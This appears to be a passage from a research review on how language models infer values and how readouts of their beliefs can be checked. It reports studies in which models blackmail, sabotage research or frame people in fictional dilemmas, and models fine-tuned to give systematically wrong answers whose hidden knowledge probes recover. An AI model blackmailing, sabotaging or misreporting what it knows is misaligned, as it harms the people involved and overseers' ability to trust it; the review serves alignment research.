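Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested which of two equally good explanations a language model adopts. They first showed the model a series of choices in which a user's values always coincided with a superficial preference, then separated the two:

| Stage | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, where the user always picks A | Avoids harm, adapts to the user | Corrects past errors, behaves the same for everyone |
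| Test | Avoids harm, behaves the same for everyone | Corrects past errors, adapts to the user |

In the test, a model that inferred the value would predict A, and one that inferred the preference for adaptive systems would predict B. The benchmark combines eleven values, such as justice and tradition, with twenty pairs of superficial preferences, in settings that include healthcare and finance.

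Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and all nine scored below 50%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 25%, and telling the models to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%. Showing 40 examples worked no better than showing 5. This is unsurprising, because more examples add no information about which feature matters when the two always coincide. A single choice in which the features differed would be more informative than all 40 examples, provided the user was consistent.

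A low score doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake, since the user might really care about adaptive systems. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable. People who were told which value each user held predicted the users' choices correctly 91% of the time. This confirms that the options express the intended values, but it doesn't show that people would infer the value from examples alone.

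The benchmark tests learning from examples in a prompt and doesn't examine activations, so a low score doesn't mean that a model fails to represent the values. The models tested date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A researcher could apply the same design to probes by training one on stories in which every wrongdoer also breaks the law, then testing it on legal betrayals and justified lawbreaking.

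### Training that carries over

Ambiguous examples can also lead to different values when a model is fine-tuned on them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained Llama model on identical conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions. The cheese examples didn't specify the value behind the preferences, so each copy generalised from the explanation in its earlier documents.

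In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training data for a more serious problem. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well, but this only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

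The improvement from training on these dilemmas didn't extend to a separate set of automated audits. Training on conversations in which users face an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives them careful advice carried over much better, although these looked less like the tests. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this advice data did as well on the original tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of the more similar dilemmas, and it had the best overall score on the audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs also carried over. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

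The smaller dataset also generalized better here, so training on less data can go together with good generalization. But the advice drew on a constitution, a long document about values, and Claude had rewritten each answer to fit it. Without the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. The number of training tokens doesn't reflect the effort of writing the constitution or the knowledge that Claude used to apply it.

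These experiments changed what models do and didn't extract their knowledge of human values. They still give reason for caution about readouts, because success on cases like the training data was weak evidence of success on other kinds of cases. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so even the wording of a short question can affect which of two sets of beliefs a model states.

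### Checking a readout on cases people cannot judge

Barnett argues that a model's answers can provide a standard of value, but the argument concerns ordinary situations, where people can check the answers. To test a readout outside those situations, researchers need cases that the labelers can't judge but someone else can.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such cases artificially. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, where the model's answers were unreliable. A probe trained on Bob's false answers averaged an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on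 correct answers to the hard questions averaged 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions closed 75% of this gap. CCS closed 54% when trained on the same easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions.

This is encouraging because the probe, trained on labels for easy cases, mostly tracked the truth rather than what the model would say. But brief fine-tuning may have added Bob's errors without changing the model's underlying knowledge. The truth might be harder to extract from a model that had learned from the start to say what evaluators accept.

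For moral judgement, researchers could train a readout on the verdicts of a panel that sees only short summaries, then test it on cases where a panel with the full evidence disagrees. If the readout rates the treatment as acceptable in the case of the forged consent form, it has learned to predict the verdicts of the panel that saw only summaries.

A model's actions offer another check on its reported beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reasons that if a reported probability p contains everything a model knows about an outcome θ, its action A should add no information about θ once p is known:

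I(A; θ | p) = 0

Suppose a model always reports a 50% chance that a patient consented, but recommends delaying treatment mainly when the patient in fact refused. Its recommendations depend on information about consent that its reports leave out. Testing for this mismatch requires a sample of cases where the truth is known, so the test can check a readout about consent but not one about whether the doctor acted wrongly.

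For moral questions, the closest substitute for a true outcome may be a later, better-informed judgement. Researchers could use a readout to predict what a panel would conclude after a day with all the evidence, then test the predictions by convening panels for a random sample of cases. Accurate predictions would justify some trust in the readout on similar cases that no panel has time to discuss.
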